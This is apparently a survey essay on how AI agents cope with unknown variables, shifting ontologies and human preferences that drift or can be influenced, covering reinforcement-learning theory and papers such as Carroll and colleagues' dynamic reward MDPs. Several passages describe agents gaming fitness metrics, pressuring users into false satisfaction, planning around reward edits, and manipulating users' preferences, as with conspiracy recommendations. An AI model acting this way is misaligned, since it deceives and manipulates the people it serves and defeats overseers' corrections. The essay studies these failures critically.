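- Two pieces of advice may conflict. Suppose the owner says that the vacuum cleaner was the better choice on Monday and the broom on Tuesday, but the two days look identical to the robot. It concludes that some unknown variable differed and asks which. She answers that the baby was asleep on Tuesday.
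- The same apparent situation may bring different rewards. Since the true reward is fixed, it must depend on something the agent doesn't know about, and the agent asks what that is.

The agent must then fit the new variable into its existing beliefs, even though it can't observe the variable's past values. Innes and Lascarides therefore discard the old counts but keep the conclusions drawn from them, and give a small share ρ of the probability to explanations that include the new variable. Suppose a robot assigns 80% probability to dust on the floor depending on foot traffic and 20% to it depending on open windows, then learns that the house has a cat. With ρ = 0.1, the old explanations keep 72% and 18%, while "traffic and cat" gets 8% and "windows and cat" gets 2%. Explanations involving the cat are no longer stuck at zero. Economists call this *reverse Bayesianism*, because it expands the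 set of possibilities, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning narrows it.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy eventually settles at or below the level of error the expert tolerates. The proof assumes that the expert is cooperative, is never wrong, and shares a formal language with the agent. It also assumes that every variable affects the best action in at least one situation.

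They tested the method on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot fetches coffee, and six yes-or-no variables and four actions give 256 combinations of state and action. The agent began with one variable, whether the user has coffee, and one action, moving. It learned the best policy unless the expert was very tolerant. In that case the expert never mentioned the umbrella, because getting wet reduced the robot's reward only slightly. The larger problem was a factory with 774,144 combinations, where the agent initially treated connecting two parts as its only goal. It came close to the best policy there, and in both problems it learned faster than an agent that started from scratch after each discovery.

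In these experiments the agent observes the true reward and is mistaken only about what the reward depends on. The household robot is worse off because it gets the +1 it expects for clearing the jigsaw. No surprising reward will ever prompt it to ask a question, so only the owner's advice could.

### Guessing the value of somewhere new

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has no expert to consult and reaches a state it didn't know existed. Zhu, Yang and colleagues present their model, the *episodic Markov decision process with growing awareness* (EMDP-GA), as the first of its kind, although Innes and Lascarides had studied unawareness six years earlier. The agent initially gives the new state the average value of the states it already knows. If three known rooms have values of 9, 5 and 1, it first values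 a newly found cellar at 5. It then updates that value from the rewards it receives there.

Their main result concerns *regret*, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. Over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

apart from logarithmic factors. If the agent runs for 100 times as many episodes, the terms containing T grow only tenfold, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first two terms also appear in the bound for an earlier method that knows every state from the beginning, and the third is the extra cost of unawareness. Zhu and colleagues point out that this cost makes no difference to the order of the bound when H is at most A/S. That requires at least as many actions as states, and most environments have far more states than actions.

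The average value of known states would be a poor first guess for the value of lava. Zhu and colleagues call the average noninformative, but in their method it serves as an optimistic upper estimate, because they assume that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known one. Their algorithm learns by overestimating what it hasn't tried and then finding out the true value, and it adds a large bonus for each untried action. An agent that had touched lava once would therefore have reason to go back and try a different action there.

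This does little harm under their assumptions. The agent sees its reward at every step, returns to the start after each episode, and always has some chance of reaching any state from any other, whatever it does, so it can get out of lava. A robot that lava would destroy would not survive to make a second visit. The method also doesn't help with the jigsaw, since it too relies on the observed reward.

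### When the concepts themselves change

In the cases so far, the agent adds a new item to a description that otherwise stays the same. Sometimes the agent replaces the description, and its goal may then refer to things that the new description doesn't include. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's ontology is its model of what exists. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, and the goal then has no clear meaning.

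de Blanc proposes translating the goal. He looks for a function φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one, together with a second function that goes the other way. He chooses the pair so that each model, translated through them, predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. The agent then values a new state by the average old value of the states that φ assigns to it.

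In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation his program found in ten runs matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to be at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the old third position, the new fourth would be worth 1 and the new middle about 0.5.

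de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also preserves the old goal, which may be the wrong thing to do. Suppose the robot's old model contained only "objects on the floor" and its new one distinguishes a half-finished jigsaw from a pile of loose pieces. If both behave like objects on the floor in the old model, the translation gives both the old value of +1 for clearing them. The robot has acquired the concept it needed, but its goal takes no account of it.

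Stuart Armstrong studies a problem he calls *model splintering*, in which features that always occurred together stop doing so. In episode *18* of the podcast AXRP (2022), he describes an AI that learns its reward from pictures of smiling people marked "happy" and unsmiling people marked "sad". Once the AI gains the ability to change the text, it can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy", and it cannot tell from the old pictures whether the reward was for the face or the word. *Technical model refinement formalism* represents a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution, so that researchers can describe the move from one imperfect model to another.

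Armstrong calls the task of extending a concept to the new model *concept extrapolation*. *CoinRun* tests it on the video game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ran past the coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then let it keep learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without showing it any rewards. Their algorithm compared the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded examples from the old ones and produced two candidate rewards. One extra bit of information identified the correct one. The resulting agent went back for the coin in a situation where an ordinary agent stayed stuck. The earlier remedy of moving the coin during training requires the designer to foresee the problem, whereas here the algorithm detected the ambiguity from the new levels.

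This is still a modest kind of discovery, since the coin had been visible all along and the algorithm had only two candidates to tell apart. It also could not tell from the new levels which candidate was right. The researchers tried a "prudent" version that did without the extra bit and maximised the average of the two rewards. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes something similar for human values. People would first extend a value using their preferences about how values should develop, such as a preference for consistency or simplicity. If several extensions still seemed reasonable, they would adopt a conservative mixture of them and accept that there was nothing more to learn. In the jigsaw example, that would be premature while the owner can still answer questions.

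## The view that the agent should track an objective that moves

The fourth view treats changes in the objective as normal. By June the household robot may know exactly what its owner wanted in March, but still be wrong to clear away her books because she has since come to find bare rooms bleak. Asking her more questions in March would not have prevented this, and neither would a longer list of things that might matter. The view draws mostly on online learning, which studies systems that must act while their data are still arriving, and continual learning, which studies systems that go on learning from one task to the next. Because the owner keeps reacting to what the robot does, it never needs a final answer about her wishes, only an estimate that is recent enough to be right and based on enough observations to be reliable. Whether it has one depends on how quickly it discounts old observations.

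### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose building agents this way on a large scale. They expect future agents to learn mainly from streams of their own experience that last for months or years. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels, because an expert who judges an action before seeing its results may reject a strategy better than any she knows.

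No single measurement captures what a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. The network then adjusts the combination based on how satisfied she says she is.

Suppose the network scores each day as 0.7 × steps + 0.3 × sleep, with both measured from 0 to 1. Waking the user at five for a long walk (steps 0.9, sleep 0.4) scores 0.75, and letting her sleep in (steps 0.5, sleep 0.9) scores 0.62, so the agent wakes her. She reports that she is exhausted, and the network changes the weights to 0.4 for steps and 0.6 for sleep. The early walk now scores 0.60 and sleeping in scores 0.74. This small amount of feedback changes what the agent learns from all her measurements.

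Silver and Sutton count a changeable reward as a safety benefit, since people could correct a bad one by trial and error. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, its reward could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

An alignment researcher who works on this type of agent replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a capable agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If her feedback is part of the reward, the agent could also pressure her into reporting that she is happy. The researcher grants that finding such faults and editing the reward works well today, but expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the edit and plan around it. Having many combinations of signals to choose from doesn't help if every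 combination is dangerous when maximized.

The critic supports that last premise with examples, not a proof, and the premise concerns agents far better at planning than a fitness app. Still, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results on regular check-ins show that Silver and Sutton are relying on a lot. In those results, correction worked when the robot changed little between checks and the owner knew the current level of everything she cared about.

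In the comments on *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reader asked what happens if the agent's situation changes faster than anyone can edit its reward. The critic tentatively suggested giving an AI human-like social and moral drives and accepting where they lead, much as people entrust the future to the next generation. The reader was comfortable with that arrangement only because later generations have so far been able to repair earlier mistakes.

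The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* points to a more practical gap: Silver and Sutton do not explain how the agent should use later evidence to revise what it learned earlier. Online learning offers a fairly precise way to do this.

### How long to remember

After seeing things put out of sight for 90 days and then left within reach for 20, the robot that counted every day equally still gave an 82% chance that the owner wanted them out of sight. If each observation instead loses a tenth of its weight each day, the estimate falls to 35% after ten days of the new habit and 12% after twenty.

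The faster robot is less accurate when the owner's preferences haven't changed. Suppose the owner has put everything away for months, then leaves a book out one evening because the phone rang. The faster robot's estimate falls from 100% to 90%, while the estimate of a robot that counts the last 100 days equally falls only to 99%.

A simple formula captures the trade-off. Suppose the agent averages its last W observations while the objective drifts by d per step. Random error in an average shrinks in proportion to W^(−1/2), so four times as many observations halve it. Meanwhile the oldest observation is out of date by about dW. Taking the total error as

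W^(−1/2) + dW

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best memory length, W = (1/(2d))^(2/3). That is about 63 observations for d = 0.001 and about 292 for d = 0.0001.

| Observations remembered | Error from noise | Total error, d = 0.001 | Total error, d = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.326 | 0.317 |
| 63 | 0.126 | 0.189 | 0.132 |
| 292 | 0.059 | 0.351 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.032 | 0.132 |

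When the objective drifts ten times more slowly, the best memory is only 4.6 times longer and the error roughly halves. At the faster drift, an agent that remembers 1,000 observations does much worse than one that remembers ten. But the agent has to choose its memory length W without being told the drift rate d, which it can estimate only from the same noisy observations.

### Scoring an agent against a moving target

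Ordinary regret can make a robot that never adapts look good. Suppose an owner wants her books cleared away for 90 days and then left out for 30, and a robot scores 1 for each day it makes the right choice and 0 for each day it doesn't. A robot that always clears the books scores 90. No other fixed habit would have scored more, so its regret against the best fixed habit is zero.

*Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best action at each step:

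Σₜ [ rₜ(aₜ*) − rₜ(aₜ) ]

Here rₜ is the reward function at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, and aₜ* is the best action available at that step. The robot that always clears the books has a dynamic regret of 30.

No agent can keep this low if the objective may jump anywhere at any moment, so the theory limits the total amount of change. The *variation budget* V is a cap on the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any action's reward from one step to the next. In 2014 Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi worked out what is achievable when the agent sees a noisy reward only for the action it takes. Over T steps, the best guarantee on dynamic regret is of order

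V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

leaving aside logarithmic factors and the number of actions. The memory formula leads to the same expression. With the best W, the error per step is 1.5 × (2d)^(1/3). If the drift is spread evenly, d is V/T, and multiplying by T steps gives about 1.9 × V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With V = 1, the expression is 100 over a thousand steps, or 0.1 per step, and 10,000 over a million steps, or 0.01 per step. So an agent steadily improves if its owner changes by a limited amount in total. But if she keeps changing at the same pace, V reaches 1,000 by the millionth step and the loss is still 0.1 per step, because the agent stays a constant lag behind her.

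It is better to count sudden changes than to add up their sizes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use *tracking regret*, which compares the agent with a benchmark that stays fixed within each of p stretches of time. Standard algorithms keep this regret to about √(pT) over T steps. Over 10,000 steps, a single jump of size 1 creates two stretches, so the bound is about 141. A hundred changes of size 0.01 create 101 stretches, so the bound is about 1,005. Both cases have a variation budget of 1, so the expression based on that budget gives 464 for each.

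All these rates assume that the agent observes the true reward for its actions. The household robot doesn't, so it would have to infer changes in the objective from the owner's reactions.

### Preferences that go out of date

Chatbot developers face the problem on a large scale because they train on human judgements collected over long periods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers, each pair labelled with the answer a person preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to an earlier version of the model.

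DPO assumes that one fixed reward underlies all the comparisons. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out that it therefore treats a change in preferences as noise. Suppose people preferred brief answers in the oldest 70 of 100 comparisons and detailed answers in the latest 30. DPO would estimate that people prefer brief answers 70% of the time, even though all the recent comparisons favor detailed ones.

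Their version, *non-stationary DPO*, gives old comparisons less weight. A comparison made at time t contributes

−γ^(T−t−1) log σ(h)

to the quantity that training minimises. T is the present, and h measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The function σ turns h into a probability. In this formula γ discounts the past, whereas the γ in an agent's return discounts the future. With γ = 0.95 and one comparison per step, the latest 30 comparisons carry 79% of the weight, so the model learns that people now prefer detailed answers 79% of the time. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

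Son and colleagues tested their method on existing datasets with simulated preference drift. For example, one automatic judge labelled the earlier comparisons and a different judge labelled the later ones, with either an abrupt or a gradual handover. They report that the method clearly beat ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. The method requires a record of when each comparison was made. It also produces a model that stays fixed after training, so, as they acknowledge, later users get a model fitted to past preferences.

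Fading every old observation equally also weakens the ones that are still true. An owner who now wants her books within reach still wants wet towels hung up, and a robot that forgets everything it learned in March has to learn about towels again. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tries to forget only what has stopped being true.

The system chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user, and it receives the user's rating only for that answer. A small neural network predicts the rating, μ, and represents each user-answer pair as a list of features, g. A matrix A⁻¹ records the system's uncertainty in each direction of those features, so each answer has an uncertainty of σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g). For each user, the system also keeps a running average of its recent prediction errors, ε, with a weight of 0.3 on the old average and 0.7 on the latest error. It shows the answer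 with the highest μ + 4εσ, so it tries uncertain answers mainly with users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

In earlier methods of this kind, the uncertainty σ only shrinks as data accumulate, but PEARL can raise it again. When an error is larger than the user's running average, PEARL adds η × error² × ggᵀ to A⁻¹, where η sets the strength of the effect. It caps the uncertainty at its starting level.

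Suppose a user cares about the length and formality of answers, and the system knows her well, with σ = 0.1 for each and ε = 0.1. She then starts to want longer answers, and the system's next prediction is off by 0.8. If η is 1, σ for length rises to about 0.8, σ for formality stays at 0.1, and ε rises to 0.59. The bonus for trying a different length rises from 0.04 to about 1.9, while the bonus for a different level of formality rises only to 0.24.

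Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, again with simulated drift. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that kept learning but always showed the answer with the highest predicted rating. It beat the best competing neural method by 2.5 points and methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. A model that had stopped learning scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing at random. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as always showing the answer with the highest predicted rating.

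They also prove that no fixed amount of exploration suits both stable and changing users, which is why they tie exploration to recent errors. However, their proofs model a change of mind as a complete reversal, with a user's favourite answer becoming her least favourite. A slow drift would be harder to notice. The system also can't tell a change of mind from a bad mood, since either one produces a surprising rating. The rule for restoring uncertainty fired in about 40% of interactions.

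### A person whose wishes change every round

The assistance games described so far keep the person's reward fixed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which her preference changes every round. She sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action, but not her preference, and responds. Both then observe the reward. They need to learn a shared code. For instance, if a robot's owner leaves her mug on the arm of the sofa, the robot has to work out whether that means she is coming back for it.

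*Assistance regret* compares the reward that a person and her assistant earn with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. One policy specifies how the person acts for each preference she might have, and the other specifies how the assistant responds to each of her actions. Her preferences can change freely while this pair stays fixed, because the policies cover all of them.

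The 63% limit mentioned earlier, exactly 1 − 1/e, arises because finding the best code is computationally hard. A person with k signals can trigger at most k different responses, and each response satisfies some of her possible preferences. Choosing the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences is the *maximum coverage problem*. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% of the best result unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore measure regret against 63% of what the best pair would earn. If that pair would average 0.9 per round, their algorithms are guaranteed only to approach 0.57.

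When the person and the assistant learn separately, this regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). The person's algorithm changes her policy about √T times in T rounds. An assistant following a target with p stretches has regret of about √(pT), and substituting √T for p gives T^(3/4). If the two agree beforehand on a sequence of actions she will use to signal each new policy, the assistant doesn't have to rediscover it, and the regret falls to about √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 100 instead of 1,000. Both results require the person to follow an algorithm too, which is a demanding assumption for everyday tasks such as tidying a living room.

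The guarantee also requires that the owner's preferences, which can follow any sequence, are set before the first round and do not react to what happens in the game. Suppose the robot earns 1 for guessing which of three things the owner wants, and she has only two gestures. Each gesture can make the robot more than 50% likely to pick at most one thing, so there is always at least one thing that the robot guesses correctly no more than half the time, whichever gesture she uses. If she wants such a thing in every round, the pair earns at most 300 on average over 600 rounds. Yet the thing she wants least often comes up at most 200 times, so a fixed code for the other two would have earned at least 400. The regret is at least a sixth of the number of rounds, however long they play.

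No real owner changes her mind to defeat her robot, so this worst case doesn't show that assistance fails with ordinary people. But it does mean the proof doesn't cover preferences that respond to the agent. Living with a robot that tidies may well change how tidy someone likes her rooms.

### Earlier goals that survive retraining

Even if the robot's reward is updated correctly, the robot may not pursue only the new reward, because its network retains what it learned under the old one. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents rewarded for reaching a coloured shape in a small maze. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, such as a red cross, then retrained separate copies of each on eight second goals, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted three million steps. They then tested every agent in mazes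 containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts per pair.

Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses attracted the agents most.

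After retraining, the agents still valued features of the first goal, including those the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's new features much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that has learned to seek red crosses already does well when the goal becomes a black cross, so it has little reason to learn about black. Reversing the order of two such goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

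In these comparisons, each training maze contained only the current goal, so the agent never lost reward during the second stage by heading for an old one. The new reward didn't cover the old goal, much as the household robot's reward doesn't cover jigsaws. A robot retrained in June only in rooms full of books might therefore leave the books out but go on hiding everything else.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It represents the agent's goals as a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change them. They fitted and tested it on 298 agents, some trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, and report that it predicts well even for kinds of training it was not fitted to. Before changing a reward, a designer could use such a model to check which old goals were likely to survive, though so far it covers only coloured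 shapes in mazes.

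## The view that someone must choose which version of a changing objective counts

An agent that knows exactly what its owner wants today may still not know whether it should act on those wishes. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow. More data about what Alice wants won't settle the choice, because she stated both wishes clearly.

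Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan (2024) add that the assistant may have helped create the second Alice. Suppose it learned in training that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages good habits. It then soothes her, and she ends up eating badly but truly content. The Alice who first asked for help might be horrified. So "do what the person wants" does not specify a single objective, even for one person whose wants the assistant knows exactly at every moment.

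### A decision process in which the reward changes

Carroll and colleagues extend the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) to a *dynamic reward MDP*, or DR-MDP. To the usual states S and actions A, it adds a set Θ of mental states the person might be in, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next mental state, so an action can change the person as well as the environment. A mental state includes beliefs and moods along with preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from people can't separate them.

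Each R_θ can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, a sober person has opinions about what a bartender should serve her when she is drunk.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is optimal under all of them, the agent can follow it. Otherwise someone has to choose a rule U(ξ) that scores a whole run ξ, and that choice determines whose evaluation counts.

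In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob's AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them immediately turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step turns him back.

| | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob has an opinion about every step, including the steps when he would be the other version. The first Bob never wants to see this material, even if he comes to believe it, while the second always wants to see it.

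Scoring each step by what Bob wants at that step may seem fair. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 for the first step and +100 for each later one, or 100H − 200 in total.

| Steps | Do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning nearly follow this rule, because they usually count each click when it happens, and earlier recommendations may already have changed the user by then.

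Carroll and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a cooking game, where a robot helps a person who comes to enjoy whichever job she does more often. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves delivering onions can get more enjoyment than someone who loves delivering plates. A robot that maximises her enjoyment at each moment has a reason to block the plates until she starts delivering onions and learns to like it.

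### Going by what the person wanted first

A designer could remove the agent's incentive to make a person easier to please by scoring every outcome by the person's initial wants. This works for Bob if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his reward. If he already is one, the best policy is to keep him one. If he later abandons those beliefs, the system will convert him back, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning his reward every few months may not release him, because he would want the same thing each time.

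Scoring an assistant by a person's initial wants can also result in the person losing those wants. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and scores each step of that life at −10. An assistant scored by his initial wants should still push him into poetry and keep him there. It has no incentive to change what he wants, but living the life he initially wanted makes him stop wanting it. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the numbers can make his later dissatisfaction arbitrarily large.

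### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it gets right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The one who lives through a moment judges it | Converts Bob if there are three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even in a single step |
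| Initial reward | The person at the start | The agent can't gain by winning over the judge | Locks in early wants, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the agent | Leaves room for her to develop | Still makes Derek a poet, and gives up on helping her develop further than she would alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided her wants develop as they would have without the agent | Excludes influence altogether | Often leaves the agent little to do |
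| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The agent ignores what it could gain by changing her later | Makes the agent less capable, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Works well if the designer picks well | Someone has to pick, and the agent can still push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each comparing the result with inaction | Leaves no version worse off by its own standard | Often permits only inaction |

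Under the final-reward rule, the best policy converts Bob in one step, because a converted Bob scores that step at +100, while an unconverted Bob scores doing nothing at only +10. The best policy for Derek is odder. It has him write poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he admires poets again when his final preferences are used for scoring. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this rule.

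Carroll and colleagues argue that no rule that works from the numbers alone, including any ninth rule we might add, can handle every case. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, while energised Diana scores it at +100 and wants nudges even when she's tired. The numbers and transitions are exactly the same as in Bob's case. Many people would protect Bob from the system but let the trainer nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the numbers can produce both results.

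A fuller description could separate the two cases, for example by recording that Bob's new wants rest on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could find and write down everything relevant. Their argument is strongest for assistants that do many different things for many people. It is weaker for a single fitness app, whose designer can look at the cases that will come up and choose a rule for them.

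### Why changing the horizon doesn't settle it

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of the result about Bob. Their theorem covers a finite, deterministic world and a person with two possible reward functions, where a specific action in a specific state permanently switches her from the first to the second. If the agent can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

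The switch loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain from it recurs at every step. Suppose the household robot could nag its owner until she stops caring where her books are. The nagging loses 30 points in all, and afterwards each day scores 1.1 instead of 1, so the robot recovers the loss after 300 days. This result depends on the theorem's use of undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, an extra 0.1 every day forever is worth at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, which is less than the 30 lost, so the robot would leave her alone.

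Changing an agent's planning horizon often replaces one kind of influence with another. A short horizon rules out some influence, because an agent that plans fewer than ten steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has less time to make up for any reward it gives up in a shorter one. But the agent also ignores the harm its influence does beyond that horizon. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait briefly pleases a reader, then leaves him disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait to every reader who still trusts it. One that plans further ahead serves ordinary news until the last step, then clickbait, because it has no later loss to count. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

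### Requiring every version to approve

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, tries to avoid choosing between versions of a person. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every version expects at least as much from it as from an agent that does nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under R_θ. Inaction always passes, so the rule adds a second condition. Among the policies that pass, the agent must pick one for which no alternative raises expected reward under one version without lowering it under another.

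In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because the original Bob scores each step of conspiracy theories 110 points below a step of doing nothing, and no other action is available to make up for it. Only inaction passes in Diana's case too, although many people would want her trainer to do something. Each additional version has a veto. If 20 versions each had a 90% chance of approving an action, independently of one another, all 20 would approve only 12% of the time. Real versions of one person agree more than that, but one version's objection is still enough to block an action.

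A policy can pass the ParetoUD test without being clearly good. For example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant could make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. Under ParetoUD, the assistant should do this, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank more. Yet his own score at each step falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and missing a higher target. Carroll and colleagues list this result as hard to assess. They also suggest that if no useful policy passes the test, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

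### Whether a single reward function could cover every version

A designer can represent changing wants in an ordinary MDP by adding θ to the state, just as she could add the date. One fixed function R(s, θ, a) then covers every version of the person. Someone might conclude that changing wants need no new theory, but Carroll and colleagues reply that somebody still has to choose the rewards. When Bob the conspiracy theorist watches another video, the designer could assign +100, which follows the real-time rule, or −100, which privileges what Bob wanted at the start.

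They also prove that a designer who has already chosen a rule U(ξ) can always turn the problem into an ordinary MDP. She stores the whole history in the state and sets the reward to zero at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ). The construction needs U from the start, so it can't help her choose it.

A related proposal is to use a form of privileged reward based on a single deeper objective, such as what Bob would want if he knew more and thought faster. To learn it, the agent would need either an accurate account of how Bob's feedback differs from his deeper wishes, or feedback from Bob in an ideal state of mind. Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that human biases can't be learned in general, and they doubt that anyone ever reaches the ideal state. They are also unsure whether people have such an objective.

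A defender of real-time reward could instead accept the result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. This assumes that it makes sense to add up the scores of different selves. It also gives each self a reason to exaggerate its scores. Over 100 steps, the first Bob could prevent his conversion by scoring the first act of influence at −10,000. The second Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

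Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of which wants count. Their examples are deliberately small and show only that each rule can go wrong. Experiments are needed to find out how often the rules would go wrong with real users.

### Weights, roles and a cheaper way to object

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on this argument. If the conspiracy theorist gets a weight of w and the original Bob gets 1 − w, and both judge every step, influence scores 200w − 100 per step and doing nothing scores 10 − 110w. Influence scores higher once w is above 110/310, or about 0.35, so equal weights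 would lead the agent to convert Bob. Someone must still choose w, and that choice decides the question the formula was meant to settle.

Other researchers would have the agent rely less on preferences. According to Tomašev and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2025) argues that preferences stand in for values, norms and reasons and can't serve as the target in their own right. On this view, annotators who compare two chatbot answers are mostly judging which is the better answer of its kind, not reporting a personal desire. An agent should therefore follow the standards that fit its setting.

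This approach can supply what the numbers for Bob and Diana leave out. People expect a personal trainer to change what a client feels like doing, but they don't expect it of a news service. A good housekeeper leaves half-finished work alone and doesn't try to change her employer's taste, in both March and June. But she also tidies the way her employer asks, so if the March and June instructions conflict, her role may not determine which to follow. Someone must also specify which role the agent has and whose standards define it.

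Two versions of a person can also be present at the same time. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective side decides whether to engage with something and whose impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm maximises the time she spends engaged. Suppose she wants calm music while she works, which she would play for 10 minutes, but a favourite singer would distract her for 30. Offering calm music gains the algorithm more time only if she accepts the singer less than a third of the time. She gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead.

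Shirali shows that users with more than a critical amount of foresight steer the algorithm, while those with less end up serving the algorithm's goal. Giving users a way to object that takes slightly more effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces the foresight they need to steer it. In the model, a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so it doesn't cover someone like Bob. The result still suggests that a designer who wants people to choose between their own competing wants should make that choice easy to express.

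### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence as unavoidable and often harmless, and propose to limit it. Their measure compares the person's wants under the agent's policy π with her wants under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀ )

where d is some measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and each Δ(t) must stay below a cap δ.

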